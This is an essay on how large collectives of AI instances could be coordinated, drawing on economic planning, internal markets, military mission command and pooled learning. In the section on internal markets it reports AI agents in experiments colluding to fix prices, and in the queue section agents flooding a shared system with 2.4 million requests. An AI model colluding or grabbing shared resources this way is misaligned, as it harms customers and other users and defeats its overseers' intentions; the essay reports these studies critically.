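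The economist Alec Nove estimated that there were 12 million distinct Soviet products in 1983. Shalizi generously assumed that a plan with that many quantities could be computed in one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to a customer in Moscow, so the plan has to count the same product separately in each place. With 1,000 places, the computation would take about 1,000 years.

Accepting a rougher answer would save very little time. Computing ideal prices and letting factories choose their own quantities wouldn't help either, because as far as Shalizi knew, the prices are just as hard to compute. Fixed costs make the problem even harder. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs fuel and a crew no matter how few passengers it carries, and no general method can handle large plans with many such costs.

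These estimates have fallen as both computers and algorithms have improved. One production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. In 2019, the computer scientists Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song proved that the number of steps only has to grow as about *n*^2.4. If a program based on their method could also solve the smaller problem in one second, Shalizi's estimate would fall from a thousand years to about six months, though their proof does not guarantee a program that fast.

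Shalizi stressed in a reply to critics, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), that scale makes planning difficult, not any barrier in principle. Planning works for problems of limited scope if the data are good and the objective is clear, and faster computers widen that scope. A planner can also divide a large problem into weakly linked parts and give each to a separate centre. But a good division is hard to compute, and the centres then have to coordinate.

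Assigning work to AI copies can be much simpler than planning the Soviet economy. Fresh copies of one model are interchangeable, so a planner can rank the tasks and hand them out in order, without matching tasks to particular copies. Once each task has a score, sorting a million of them takes about 20 million comparisons, which is trivial for a computer.

Matching instances to tasks becomes a problem once the instances have different contexts. A million instances and a million tasks make a trillion possible pairs. If an instance must read 100 tokens to judge each pair, judging them all would cost $800 million at Fable 5.2's input price. If each instance considered only ten tasks related to its recent work, the cost would fall to $8,000. The collective would miss some good matches, but it could afford to repeat the matching every few minutes.

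### When a few prices are enough

Leonid Hurwicz, who had studied under Hayek, began a line of research on how much information participants in an economy have to exchange. He and later economists showed that, under certain conditions, a market can confirm that an allocation is efficient with participants exchanging as few numbers as in any method in a broad class. However many participants there are, a market with 100 goods needs to send each of them only 100 prices, and each replies with the amounts it wants to buy or sell. But finding the right prices may take many rounds of messages.

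The conditions exclude large fixed costs and goods that come only in whole units. Many tasks don't meet these conditions, since half of a design may be worthless without the other half. In *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, Nisan and Segal considered how to divide indivisible items between two agents when each knows only what the items are worth to itself. They proved that any method guaranteed to find the best division must also reveal a price for every possible bundle of items. Ten items make 1,023 bundles, and 50 items make more than a quadrillion.

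This result applies to a central planner as well as to a market, even if both agents are honest. But it describes the worst case, in which the value of a bundle may have no simple relation to the values of its parts. A collective can avoid much of the difficulty by grouping tightly linked tasks into one job before it asks for bids. Whoever groups them has to understand how the tasks fit together, so the market still depends on some planning.

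### Price or quota?

A centre that needs something from its units can set a quota, or it can offer a price and let each unit decide how much to supply. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Martin Weitzman, 1974) compares the two. If the centre knew everything, the choice would not matter, because every quota has a price that would produce the same amount. Weitzman also argued that choosing the right price takes as much information as choosing the right quantity, contrary to the common belief that it takes less. The two methods differ when a unit's costs turn out higher or lower than the centre expected. The unit must still meet a quota whatever the cost, but if it is offered a price it can adjust how much it supplies.

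Suppose a collective wants one unit to give up compute for an urgent task, and only the unit knows how valuable its current work is. After the unit has given up *q* thousand chip-hours, the next hour costs it 10 + *q* + *θ* dollars in lost work. The centre knows only that *θ* is equally likely to be 4 or −4. It can order the unit to give up 20,000 hours or offer $30 an hour, which will bring in 20,000 hours on average.

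The better choice depends on the urgent task. If the task is to search programs for flaws, each extra hour might be worth $30 however many hours the search has already used. If the task is a training run designed for 20,000 hours, the value of another hour might fall steeply, by $3 for every thousand hours already used. The table shows how much value the collective would lose compared with a centre that knew *θ*.

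| Urgent task | Ideal amount (thousand hours) | Loss with quota | Loss with price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for flaws | 16 or 24 | $8,000 | none |
| Training run | 19 or 21 | $2,000 | $18,000 |

At $30 an hour, the unit supplies 24,000 hours if its own work is less valuable than expected and 16,000 if it is more valuable. That is ideal for the search, but it leaves the training run with far too much compute or far too little. Weitzman's example was a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights, where too few would be a disaster and extra flights would be useless.

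In general, if the cost of another unit rises at a rate *c* and its benefit falls at a rate *b*, the advantage of a price over a quota is

*σ*²(*c* − *b*)/(2*c*²),

where *σ*² is the variance of the unknown part of the cost. A price is better when *c* is larger than *b*, and a quota is better when *b* is larger. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, found that the same rule can hold when several governments affected by one another's pollution each choose their own policy.

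Prices tend to work better relative to a central plan as the collective grows. One unit in the example may supply 20 per cent more or less than the centre expected. If 100 such units have unrelated costs, these differences partly cancel out, and the total is typically about 2 per cent off. This advantage disappears if the same event makes every unit's work more valuable.

The choice between prices and quotas matters less when planners and producers can react quickly. Weitzman pointed out that it would not matter at all if planners could revise their instructions continually and producers responded at once. He thought the ideal instruction, a full schedule of what to do in every circumstance, would be too expensive to draw up and too hard to understand. AI instances can read long schedules and receive new orders within seconds, so they could often use such a schedule. The choice would still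 matter for decisions that take time to reverse, such as reserving chips for a month-long training run.

### Stepping in only when it helps

A collective could also let thousands of small teams run themselves and have the centre step in only where that would improve the result. It should then do at least as well as the teams would on their own. Oliver Williamson called this selective intervention, and in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985) he asked why large firms cannot do it. His earlier model of control loss does not explain this, because a firm that buys a smaller competitor could avoid the loss by leaving it alone.

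Williamson's explanation relies mainly on incentives. The owner of a small firm keeps its profits, and so has a reason to look after the machines and keep costs down. After a takeover, the former owner becomes a manager. The parent company can promise to share the unit's profits and not to interfere, but it controls the accounts and can charge the unit for costs from elsewhere in the company. It can also break the promise whenever it sees an advantage in interfering. The manager expects this, so takes less care and may spend time lobbying the parent for favours.

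Copies with a shared goal would not have these problems, but the centre would still have to recognize when stepping in would help. Suppose it would help in 5 per cent of decisions and do as much harm in each of the others. Out of 1,000 decisions, a centre that spots 90 per cent of the helpful cases makes 45 good interventions. If it also intervenes by mistake in 10 per cent of the other 950, it makes 95 bad ones, and the teams would have done better without it. The centre would do more good than harm only if it intervened by mistake in less than about 5 per cent of those 950 decisions.

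A centre that knew how often it was wrong would intervene less, or not at all. Copies could therefore solve most of Williamson's puzzle if they judged their own accuracy well, which current models do not always do. The centre would also need compute to examine all 1,000 decisions and find the 50 it could improve.

If selective intervention worked, a million instances could always match the output of 100,000 separate teams of ten, apart from the resources the centre used. That would rule out most diseconomies of scale for work that a team of ten can do alone. It would not rule them out for a single design too large for any small team, because the centre could not leave the teams to work independently.

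### Internal markets in practice

Human firms seldom use prices to run themselves. Weitzman remarked that internal pricing "does not itself pass the market test" and reported that Ford and General Motors tried it on a limited scale in the 1960s before returning to ordinary planning. He admitted that this might not prove much, because a firm may exist to manage the activities that prices handle badly.

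In 1991 Lars Kolind, chief executive of the Danish hearing-aid maker Oticon, abolished its departments and job titles. Project leaders competed for staff, and employees chose which projects to join. A committee of senior managers approved projects and could stop them. Oticon's profits recovered, but from 1996 it returned to a more conventional structure. The economist Nicolai Foss attributed the retreat largely to the committee, which kept interfering in projects it had approved, so that employees stopped trusting the freedom they had been given. AI instances would not become discouraged in this way, but cancelling a project would still waste the work they had put into it.

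Software designers have used bidding to assign tasks since at least 1980, when Reid Smith published the Contract Net protocol. One machine announces a task, other machines bid, and the first machine picks a winner. The winner can split the task and announce the parts in the same way. In Smith's example, a network of sensors tracks vehicles, and each bid describes a sensor's position and equipment. The bids contain no prices, because all the machines are working on one problem.

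Contract Net leaves much of the judgement to the machines with local knowledge, as Hayek recommended, but it can require many messages. If a million instances each read a million announcements, they have to judge the same trillion pairs as before. Smith therefore allowed a machine to send an announcement only to likely candidates, but the machine then needs some idea of who they are.

In 1988, Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed a market with real prices. In their "agoric" systems, named after the Greek word for marketplace, programs would buy processor time at auction and pay rent for storage. A program whose output no other program bought would run out of money and stop, so no central scheduler would have to judge its value.

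In 2009, Google engineers described a working experiment with an internal market. Teams bid for long-term shares of the processors, memory and storage in the company's data centres. Prices rose where capacity was scarce, and some teams moved their work to less crowded sites. Others paid a large premium to stay, because moving would have required expensive changes to their software. A central planner might have found it hard to tell which teams could move easily.

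Central planning remains common for faster decisions. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern Branwen notes that a cleaning contractor does not set its janitors' schedules by auction, and that data centres use linear programming to assign running jobs to machines, which saves electricity while keeping delays short. He expects such planning to spread.

Some recent AI systems also use bidding. In DALA (2025), agents bid for the chance to speak in a group discussion, which reduces the number of low-value messages. In Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market from the same year, AI customers tended to accept the first offer they received, so sellers gained 10 to 30 times as much from replying quickly as from offering better quality. An internal market with such buyers would give work to the fastest bidder instead of the most suitable one.

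Internal markets can also create new conflicts of interest within a collective. Anthropic put three to eight agents with identical costs into a pricing game and told each to maximize its own profit. The agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and when they had no direct channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. If a collective tells its units to maximize their own profits, they may overcharge one another in the same way. It would be safer to have each instance report its costs honestly and let ordinary software calculate the prices.

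### 2.4 million requests for 117 jobs

Another of Anthropic's experiments suggests that agents with neither a plan nor a market can flood a shared system with requests. The agents had to manage job queues for a system with limited capacity, and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

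An agent that asks more often than the others is more likely to get a free place, so each agent's choice made some sense. But when every copy does the same, none gains an advantage. Anthropic suggests that a shared forum might let agents agree on rules, though whether they did would depend on their instructions and on the model.

The experiment is weak evidence about how agents would behave with better tools, and simple software could have prevented the flood. With a numbered queue, each job needs only one request. But a queue takes jobs in order of arrival, and a collective would want the most valuable jobs to go first. No agent can compare the value of its job with that of thousands of others it has not seen, but if every agent sent one honest score with its request, the software could accept the 117 jobs with the highest scores. Copies may be better at such scoring than people, because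 they would probably interpret the scale in similar ways.

### A test from outside

A collective could assign every task efficiently and still be doing the wrong work. Branwen argues that internal planning therefore needs a slower, cruder test from outside, such as profit and loss. A company might successfully reward its departments for attracting daily users while losing money on each user. It would eventually go bankrupt, however good its internal figures looked. Branwen calls a market "a weighing machine, not a thinking machine", so planners still have to come up with the ideas it tests.

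The outside test is slow because a bankruptcy doesn't show which of a company's many decisions caused it. Suppose a policy raises a firm's chance of surviving the year from 50 to 55 per cent. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting this from survival alone, an observer would need to compare about 1,600 firms that use the policy with 1,600 that do not. An economy with thousands of firms can provide enough cases for this comparison, but a single giant collective is only one case.

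Growth can also weaken the test by removing outside prices. In *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, Shalizi points out that a firm can decide between making more towels and more nappies because it knows what each will sell for. The planners of a whole economy set those prices themselves, so a profit at those prices is no evidence that the plan is good. A collective that absorbed its suppliers and customers would move towards the planners' position. A shared goal does not remove this diseconomy of scale, because every instance could be working loyally towards a badly chosen target.

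Work can be tested by measures other than profit. In his reply to critics, Shalizi accepted that planners could have other clear objectives, and he had already noted that unsold stock, like a price, can reveal a mistake. Programs and mathematical proofs can also be tested without reference to profit, so a collective working on them could grow very large and still detect its mistakes. But a correct proof of a useless theorem would also pass, so much depends on whether someone outside the collective chose the problems.

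Patel accepts Branwen's argument but expects the balance to shift as AI firms gain faster feedback and the ability to copy successful parts exactly. These firms could give more compute to departments that perform well and less to those that don't, as a market does with firms. Copying would make comparisons of performance far more informative than they are in human companies, because thousands of identical teams could try different policies on real customers at the same time. It would help less with a ten-year research programme, because most of the decisions must be made before the result is known.

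## What does military command show about directing many units?

Generals also make most of their decisions before they know the result, and they cannot fight the same battle repeatedly to compare plans. Armies resemble a large collective in other ways too. Some have had a million or more members, all officially pursuing one aim. Their commanders rely on late and incomplete reports, and their communications often fail. Unlike most firms, they also face an opponent who reacts to their moves and who hides, lies and cuts telephone lines to make their decisions worse.

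Military writers distinguish two ways of directing units. In detailed command, commanders tell each unit what to do, how and when. In mission command, they give each subordinate a goal, the reason for it and the resources to achieve it, and let the subordinate choose the method. In practice, commanders mix the two.

### From Prussia to the US Army

Mission command began as a Prussian idea, *Auftragstaktik*. After Napoleon defeated the Prussian army at Jena in 1806, reformers concluded that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff and could respond faster if free to decide for themselves. The US Army's *Mission Command* (2019), its manual on the subject, singles out Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the general staff in 1857. Moltke did not trust any plan beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force, so he issued only essential orders and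 left tactics to the commanders on the spot. He warned that a commander who keeps intervening makes subordinates less effective and takes on more tasks than one person can finish.

According to Israel Defense's *The Art of Successful Command*, a review of Martin van Creveld's *Command in War* (1985), Moltke's staff had no more than 70 officers in 1870, when it directed about a million troops against France. That is one staff officer for every 14,000 soldiers. A staff that small could not have made most decisions for the many officers leading troops in the field.

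American commanders used similar methods before they had a name for them. In 1864 Ulysses Grant told William Sherman to break up the Confederate army facing him and damage the enemy's resources, then asked Sherman to send back his own plan. Under regulations from 1905, officers were to avoid detailed instructions if the situation might change before an order arrived. According to an earlier US Army manual, *ADRP 6-0* (2012), mission command has been the Army's preferred style since the 1980s. Practice has not always matched the manuals. When the Army was preparing the 2019 edition, General Townsend said many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere", as Joint Base Langley-Eustis reported.

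The 2019 manual lists seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. The first four must be in place before a commander can safely let subordinates choose the method. Commander's intent is a statement of an operation's purpose and the result the commander wants, so that subordinates can keep working towards that result when the plan fails. It should be clear to soldiers two levels down, and anything longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long.

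The manual also explains when to keep tighter control. An air assault needs precise timing while helicopters are carrying and landing the troops, but much less once the troops are fighting on the ground. A pursuit offers many chances that a unit would miss if it had to coordinate its movements with the others. This fits Thompson's argument that the links between tasks determine how much coordination they need.

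Evidence that mission command wins battles is mostly anecdotal. Roman (1997), in *The Command or Control Dilemma*, reports that German units in the Second World War often counterattacked within 30 minutes of losing a position, while American, British, Russian and French units usually took hours. German commanders who lost contact with headquarters could pursue objectives set two levels above them without asking permission. But Germany lost the war despite this speed, some of which may have come from training and experience.

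### More radios in Vietnam

Van Creveld argued that mission command is still necessary even when better communications let headquarters find out what each unit knows and decide for it. In his view, centralizing control reduces uncertainty at the top but increases it at the bottom. A general with more reports may feel better informed, while a battalion commander who must wait for orders does not know what the battalion will be doing in an hour. Van Creveld described the history of command as an endless search for certainty, in which armies collected more information and then needed more still. Arndt's *Information Age Command and Control* quotes van Creveld's warning that badly used communications technology can become "part of the disease" it should cure.

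Van Creveld's main modern example was the American war in Vietnam. According to Roman, the US military had one radio for every 38.6 soldiers in the Second World War and one for every 4.5 in Vietnam. According to StrategyPage's *Leadership* (2016), a battalion commander in the middle of a fight might have the brigade, division and corps commanders circling overhead in helicopters, all giving advice or orders by radio, and the White House could telephone as well. Each of them could see part of the battle and had a reason to ask for more information, and the battalion commander had to answer them while trying to run the battle.

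The planners' computers did not solve the problem. In *Cyberneticizing the American War Machine*, Bousquet argues that the planners concentrated on what they could count and ignored the risks of inaccurate or excessive data. Vietnam is only one case, however, and the United States had other difficulties there. For example, its army was trained for conventional war but was fighting guerrillas. The case shows that plentiful communication can coexist with poor decisions, but not how much the radios contributed to the failure.

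Later American operations suggest that the effect depends on what commanders do with the information. Joseph Metcalf, who commanded the task force that invaded Grenada in 1983, remembered how superiors had interfered in Vietnam and deliberately sent his own a great deal of information. Roman reports that this reassured them and they mostly left him alone. In a later naval operation in the Persian Gulf, the commander at sea, his superior in Florida and the Pentagon all used the same picture of where ships were. They needed to communicate much less, and the superiors felt less need to take control.

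Instances could avoid much of the reporting burden that Vietnam's battalion commanders faced. If six layers of managers each demanded a 500-token report every hour, a worker writing 100 tokens a second would spend less than 1 per cent of its output on them, and a fork could write the reports while the original kept working. But managers with partial information could still send the worker conflicting orders. Easier reporting might make such conflicts more common, because every manager would know enough to form an opinion about what the worker should do.

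### Power to the edge

David Alberts and Richard Hayes took a more hopeful view of communications in *Power to the Edge* (2003). They argued that armies had gained little from networks because the networks had been attached to old hierarchies. In the "edge organization" they proposed, everyone can access shared information, and the people closest to events have the authority to act on it. Leaders emerge as the situation requires, and units coordinate directly instead of through a common superior. In *Organizing on the Edge*, Scott objected that the book took too narrow a view of organizations, neglected similar organizational forms outside the military and underestimated how hard it is to change an established institution.

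The US Defense Department supported a laboratory game, ELICIT, to compare hierarchical and "edge" organizations. In its standard version, 17 players try to work out who will commit a fictional terrorist attack, what the target is, and where and when it will happen. The software gives each player four of 68 facts, some of them useless. Players cannot talk, but they can send facts to one another or post them on four web pages, one for each question. In the hierarchical version, four teams of four each work on one question and see only their own page, while a coordinator sees all four. In the edge version, nobody is in charge and everyone can see every page.

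Researchers who use the game have generally concluded that edge groups are more agile, but the results are less clear. An analysis of games from several countries found that hierarchical and edge groups worked in broadly similar ways in practice. The game's rules may have kept the hierarchy from behaving much like a real one. Other experiments found that trust had different effects in the two forms, and that high-trust groups did not necessarily perform well.

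Edge organizations had a larger advantage in computer simulations. Under conditions meant to represent industrial-age warfare, a simulated hierarchy took 227 days to complete its work and an edge organization took 223. Under twenty-first-century conditions, the hierarchy took 314 days and the edge organization took 235. The modellers still had to check these simulations against real organizations, so the 79-day gap may reflect their assumptions about how each form works.

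ELICIT is a mild test of command because the puzzle has a correct answer and no opponent is trying to mislead the players. At this size, AI could also avoid the problem by giving one instance all 68 facts, which would take fewer than 1,400 tokens at 20 tokens each. With a million players and four facts each, the facts would fill 80 context windows of a million tokens, so no single instance could read them all at once. The choice between a hierarchy and an open network would then matter again, but an experiment with 17 people gives little indication of which would work better.

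Roman proposed a compromise several years before *Power to the Edge*. Everyone would share information as in a network, but a hierarchy with few layers would still make the hardest decisions, such as which units to put at risk. Copies of an AI would still need some way to choose between incompatible plans that looked equally good, even though they would not need such a hierarchy to settle conflicts of interest.

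### What copies already share

Armies spend years creating the four conditions for mission command, but copies of one model would start with some of them. Competence is the simplest example. A human commander must judge each subordinate's ability before deciding how much freedom to allow, while a developer can test one copy and learn roughly what the others can do.

Soldiers usually need shared experience to trust each other, which becomes a problem when an army regroups its units mid-campaign. The Army's manual suggests that strangers rely on their common training until they know one another better. Copies of an AI model have identical training, so a collective could reorganize every few minutes without losing much trust. The instances would still need to check that a message came from a colleague, which they can do with digital signatures.

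Copies of a model have only some of the shared understanding they need without working to build it. They would interpret doctrine in similar ways, and an instance that loses contact can guess what its neighbours will do, though tests of current models suggest that such guesses are often wrong. The manual calls shared understanding "perishable", which is just as true for copies, because their weights don't include new events such as the enemy destroying a bridge that morning.

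Clear intent would be cheap to distribute to AI instances. Soldiers must remember a commander's intent without a written order, so armies keep it short and usually expect them to know only the intent of the two levels above them. An instance could be given the intent of every level above it. With six levels and 200 tokens for each, a million instances would read 1.2 billion tokens, which would cost $9,600 at Fable 5.2's input price. This would help only if the commander knew what result it wanted and expressed it clearly. An ambiguous sentence might lead a million copies to the same wrong interpretation.

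One of Moltke's reasons for delegating was that a commander who intervenes everywhere runs out of time. This reason would also be weaker for an AI commander that can be copied. If 100 units each need a two-minute decision every hour, one commander would need 200 minutes an hour to make them all. Four copies could keep up, though they would have to reconcile their decisions. Detailed command might therefore become practical at sizes where people cannot use it.

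Faster planning would help too. In the 1991 Gulf War, American air forces worked from a daily plan of some 5,000 pages that took three days to prepare, according to the foreword to Roman's study. If each target has a 2 per cent chance of moving in any hour, only 23 per cent will still be in place after 72 hours. A collective that could produce the same plan in an hour would find 98 per cent of them in place.

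However, an opponent with AI would also move faster. Roman reproduces General Gordon Sullivan's rough estimates of how the pace of war has changed.

| War | Time to understand events | Time to decide | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Revolution | Weeks | Months | A season |
| American Civil War | Days | Weeks | A month |
| Second World War | Hours | Days | A week |
| Gulf War | Minutes | Hours | A day |
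| Future war | Continuous | Immediate | Under an hour |

Lacey (2026) argues in *Humanity's Last Order* that if that trend continues, war could become too fast for human thought, and a commander's intent could decide who wins. His argument is strongest when a person commands much faster machines. An AI commander could keep up with its units, but messages would still take time to reach it, and some would never arrive.

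### What an opponent can still do

An opponent can jam the link to a group of drones however clever the drones are. This creates the kind of network partition that the CAP theorem describes, and the isolated group has to act on old information or wait. Mission command is largely a way of preparing for this, because the commander can tell each unit in advance which decisions it may make alone and which it must leave until the link returns. Copies of an AI could follow such rules more consistently than people, but two isolated groups might still attack the same target and leave another untouched. This may soon be a practical problem, since the Pentagon plans to unite its scattered drone efforts under an Autonomous Warfare Command that would be operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

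Deception may be more dangerous to copies of an AI than to people. Suppose a trick has a 10 per cent chance of fooling any one commander. Among 100 people who judge it independently, about ten will fall for it, and the others may notice that something is wrong. If 100 copies all see the same evidence and reason in the same way, the average is still ten, but there is a 10 per cent chance that all of them will be fooled at once. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, call a similar danger "algorithmic monoculture". They worry that commanders who all rely on the same models will lose the variety of judgement that lets people see what the models miss. An opponent who captured a machine with the model's weights on it could also test deceptions in private until one worked.

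A collective could reduce this risk by using several models or by telling some instances to argue against the majority view. Both methods give up some of the predictability that makes copies easy to coordinate.

An army's own deceptions also limit how much it can share with its troops. During the Gulf War, American marines off the coast of Kuwait prepared for a landing that was a ruse. Roman notes that if they had known, they might have behaved differently and given the plan away. Instances could act out a false plan more convincingly than tired marines, but an opponent might capture one and read its context. A commander would therefore have reasons to keep some plans from most of the collective, even if every member were loyal.

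Scarce resources cause conflicts even when every unit understands the commander's intent. Suppose ten units share one reserve force, and each has a 30 per cent chance of needing it each day. Two or more will need it on 85 per cent of days, and each can honestly argue that helping it serves the common purpose. Their needs then have to be compared, which a central program can do while communications work, using honest scores from the units, as in an ordinary queue for compute. If jamming blocks the scores, the commander will need to have divided the reserve in advance, and some of it will probably be in the wrong place.

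### Fear, fatigue and loyalty

The number of officers in an army probably overstates the number of managers that a collective of AI instances would need. Much of an officer's work is to keep frightened and exhausted people fighting and to stop them from running away or surrendering, whereas instances do not need sleep or encouragement. According to a paper from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, mission command "exploits the human element", including trust, force of will and creativity, so some of the qualities that doctrine asks of a leader may have little to do with processing information.

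Armies also train people to accept risk, because an officer who fears blame may wait for orders while an opportunity passes. An instance has no career to protect, but it may still be too cautious or too reckless, and its copies would probably share the fault. Correcting that fault could be much quicker than changing the habits of an officer corps. An army loses most of what its soldiers had learned when they die, but a collective can keep an instance's records after the enemy destroys its machine, if they were sent to another machine before the link failed.

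## Can pooled experience outweigh coordination costs?

A collective that keeps its instances' records can also learn from them. Each new member then brings experience as well as labour. If all the others can use that experience, growth could make every instance more productive even while making the collective harder to coordinate. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how soon extra experience stops being useful.

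### The experience curve

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of building a particular aeroplane at a particular factory falls by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubles. Hirschmann (1964) explains the usual figure for aircraft, which is 80 per cent. The eighth plane takes 80 per cent as much labour as the fourth, and the hundredth takes 80 per cent as much as the fiftieth. If the first plane costs *C*, the *n*th costs

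*Cn*^(−0.322),

because 2 to the power −0.322 is 0.8. Twenty doublings multiply output by just over a million and bring the cost down to 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2 per cent of what it was at first.

Kenneth Arrow built a theory of economic growth on this effect in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962). One of his examples was the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, where output per hour rose by nearly 2 per cent a year for 15 years without new investment.

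Experience may not explain all of the fall in costs that accompanies higher output, because a product that becomes cheaper for another reason will also sell more. To separate the two effects, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer studied military production in the Second World War, when military need, not price, determined output. They attributed roughly half of the fall in costs to experience and half to a general trend over time. On an 80 per cent curve, each doubling of output reduces costs to 80 per cent of their previous level, so a millionfold increase would reduce them to about 1 per cent. If experience accounted for only half of that curve, the same increase would reduce them to 11 per cent.

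Human organizations also lose some of what they learn. Linda Argote found that some become far more productive with experience while others hardly improve, partly because of forgetting and staff turnover. In *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations* (1995), Eric Darr, Argote and Dennis Epple followed 36 pizza stores in Pennsylvania for a year and a half. The cost of each pizza fell as a store gained experience, but the knowledge faded quickly. It spread only between stores with the same owner, although all 36 belonged to one chain.

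If a store adds *q* pizzas' worth of experience each month and loses a share *d* of what it has, its experience levels off at *q*/*d*. A store that loses a tenth each month never has more than ten months' worth, so its costs eventually stop falling. But forgetting is not inevitable. Earlier research had reported rapid forgetting at the American shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships during World War II. *How much did the Liberty shipbuilders forget?* (2007) used original records from the National Archives and found much less forgetting, possibly none.

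### A million similar jobs

A collective could avoid most of these losses, because it can store its records permanently and open them to every member. In the ideal case, a million instances each do one job and share everything they learn, and the next job takes about 1 per cent as much effort as the first. But each of the million jobs would take the full effort, because the instances do them at the same time and cannot use one another's lessons. Some lessons might not appear at all, since certain problems become visible only after someone has fixed an earlier one.

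The jobs may also be so alike that most instances learn the same thing. Arrow noted that repeating essentially the same problem brings sharply diminishing returns. Statisticians have a formula for repeated measurements that overlap, which gives a rough idea of the loss. If the lessons from any two jobs have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* jobs are worth

*n*/(1 + *ρ*(*n* − 1))

completely different ones, a number that can never exceed 1/*ρ*. The table applies this to a million jobs and an 80 per cent curve.

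| Correlation between jobs | Equivalent number of different jobs | Cost of the next job |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 1.2% |
| 0.0001 | 9,900 | 5% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 11% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 48% |

A large collective has its greatest advantage with rare events. If a dangerous situation arises once in 100 million miles of driving, a car that covers 50,000 miles a year would encounter it about once in 2,000 years, while a fleet of 4,000 such cars would encounter it about twice a year. Each doubling of the fleet exposes it to situations half as common, which usually matter less to the average journey.

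### Notes, records and weights

The quickest way for copies to share a lesson is to write it down. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) describes "skills", folders of instructions and other files that an agent can use without retraining. In *SkillClaw* (2026), agents working for different users upload records of their sessions. A central program periodically turns these records into new or improved skills and sends them to every agent, so the agents don't need to communicate directly.

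Software can deliver a written skill to every instance within seconds. At Claude Fable 5.2's input price, a million instances could each read a 1,000-token skill for a total of $8,000. But if each instance also contributed a skill of that length, the library would contain a billion tokens, a thousand times what fits in a one-million-token window. Even a catalogue with 20 tokens per skill would fill 20 windows. The collective would therefore have to merge duplicates and search the library selectively. It would also have to test changes and retire outdated or unsafe skills, both of which *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) lists as part of maintaining such libraries.

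Written notes leave out anything an instance cannot put into words, and they may leave out failures too. *SkillsVote* (2026) adds only successful, reusable discoveries to its library, which keeps the library short but could let other agents repeat failed attempts.

Training on pooled records can change habits that are hard to describe, but it takes longer. Cursor, which makes programming software, retrains its coding model, Composer, on its users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours that collects billions of tokens from these interactions, adjusts the model's weights and tests the result.

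A common rule of thumb is that training on a token takes about three times as much computation as writing it. A collective that trained on everything it wrote would therefore use more computation for training than for work, so it would have to train on only a sample. But it has to train only once, however many copies use the new weights. If the sample stays the same size, the training computation per copy falls as the collective grows.

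New weights, like a new model, make every instance's cached text useless. Carlini's agents cost about $18.50 each to run for five hours. If the weights changed every five hours, reprocessing 500,000 tokens of context would cost another $4 per agent each time, an increase of more than a fifth. A collective could avoid this by waiting to update each instance until its session ended.

The third method is to train copies separately and then combine the changes in their weights. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton thinks this gives digital minds a great advantage over people. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), he argued that a brain's knowledge depends on its particular hardware, so it can reach another brain only through imitation, which is slow. Thousands of identical digital models can each study different data and then average what they have learned.

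Copying a model's weights conveys information far faster than speech does. Speech conveys about 39 bits a second. A model with 12 billion 16-bit weights contains 192 billion bits, which would take 156 years to convey at that rate but 96 seconds over a two-gigabit-per-second link. This comparison exaggerates the advantage, because most of those bits are not new knowledge.

Averaging works best when the copies stay nearly identical. In ordinary large-scale training, they combine their changes after every step, which requires a very fast network. A method called DiLoCo lets them train alone for many steps first. If *M* copies start with weights *θ* and the *m*th has weights *θ*ₘ after training on its own data, the average change is

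Δ = (1/*M*) Σ(*θ* − *θ*ₘ).

A second calculation uses Δ to update the shared weights, and every copy continues training from the updated weights. The longer the copies train alone, the less they need to communicate, but the more their changes may conflict. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) examines whether methods developed for combining specialized models could reduce these conflicts. Hanson's objection to merging specialized copies applies here too, so averaging suits general skills better than specialist ones.

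*Not Every Sync Is Safe* (2026) points out that combining updates can also take resources away from other work, because the same machines may be serving customers. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reduces the time copies spend waiting by keeping them only roughly synchronized.

### Training across distant data centres

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes how Google trained a single model with 12 billion weights across data centres in four American regions, over links of two to five gigabits a second. Training was more than 20 times as fast as conventional methods would have been. In a simulation of eight data centres, the new method needed 0.84 gigabits a second of bandwidth, compared with 198 for the conventional one.

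The method also reduces a diseconomy of scale in the hardware. If each chip fails once a year on average, a system with 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds, and in conventional training one failure can stop every chip. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) divides the chips into groups called learners, so that a failure interrupts only one group. A central program combines the updates from whichever learners are ready. The table shows the simulated share of chip time spent on useful training.

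| Learners | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| 8 | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 | 99% | 93% | 86% |

The resulting models were about as good as conventionally trained ones. With failures simulated for 1.2 million chips, a five-billion-weight model trained with eight learners averaged 69.8 per cent on language tests, compared with 69.7 per cent for conventional training. But combining updates too early lowered performance. In a test with chips of different speeds, the average score on image tasks was 37.6 per cent when the program waited for all eight learners and 25.7 per cent when it combined updates as soon as one was ready. Adding a short wait for the others raised the score to 37.0 per cent.

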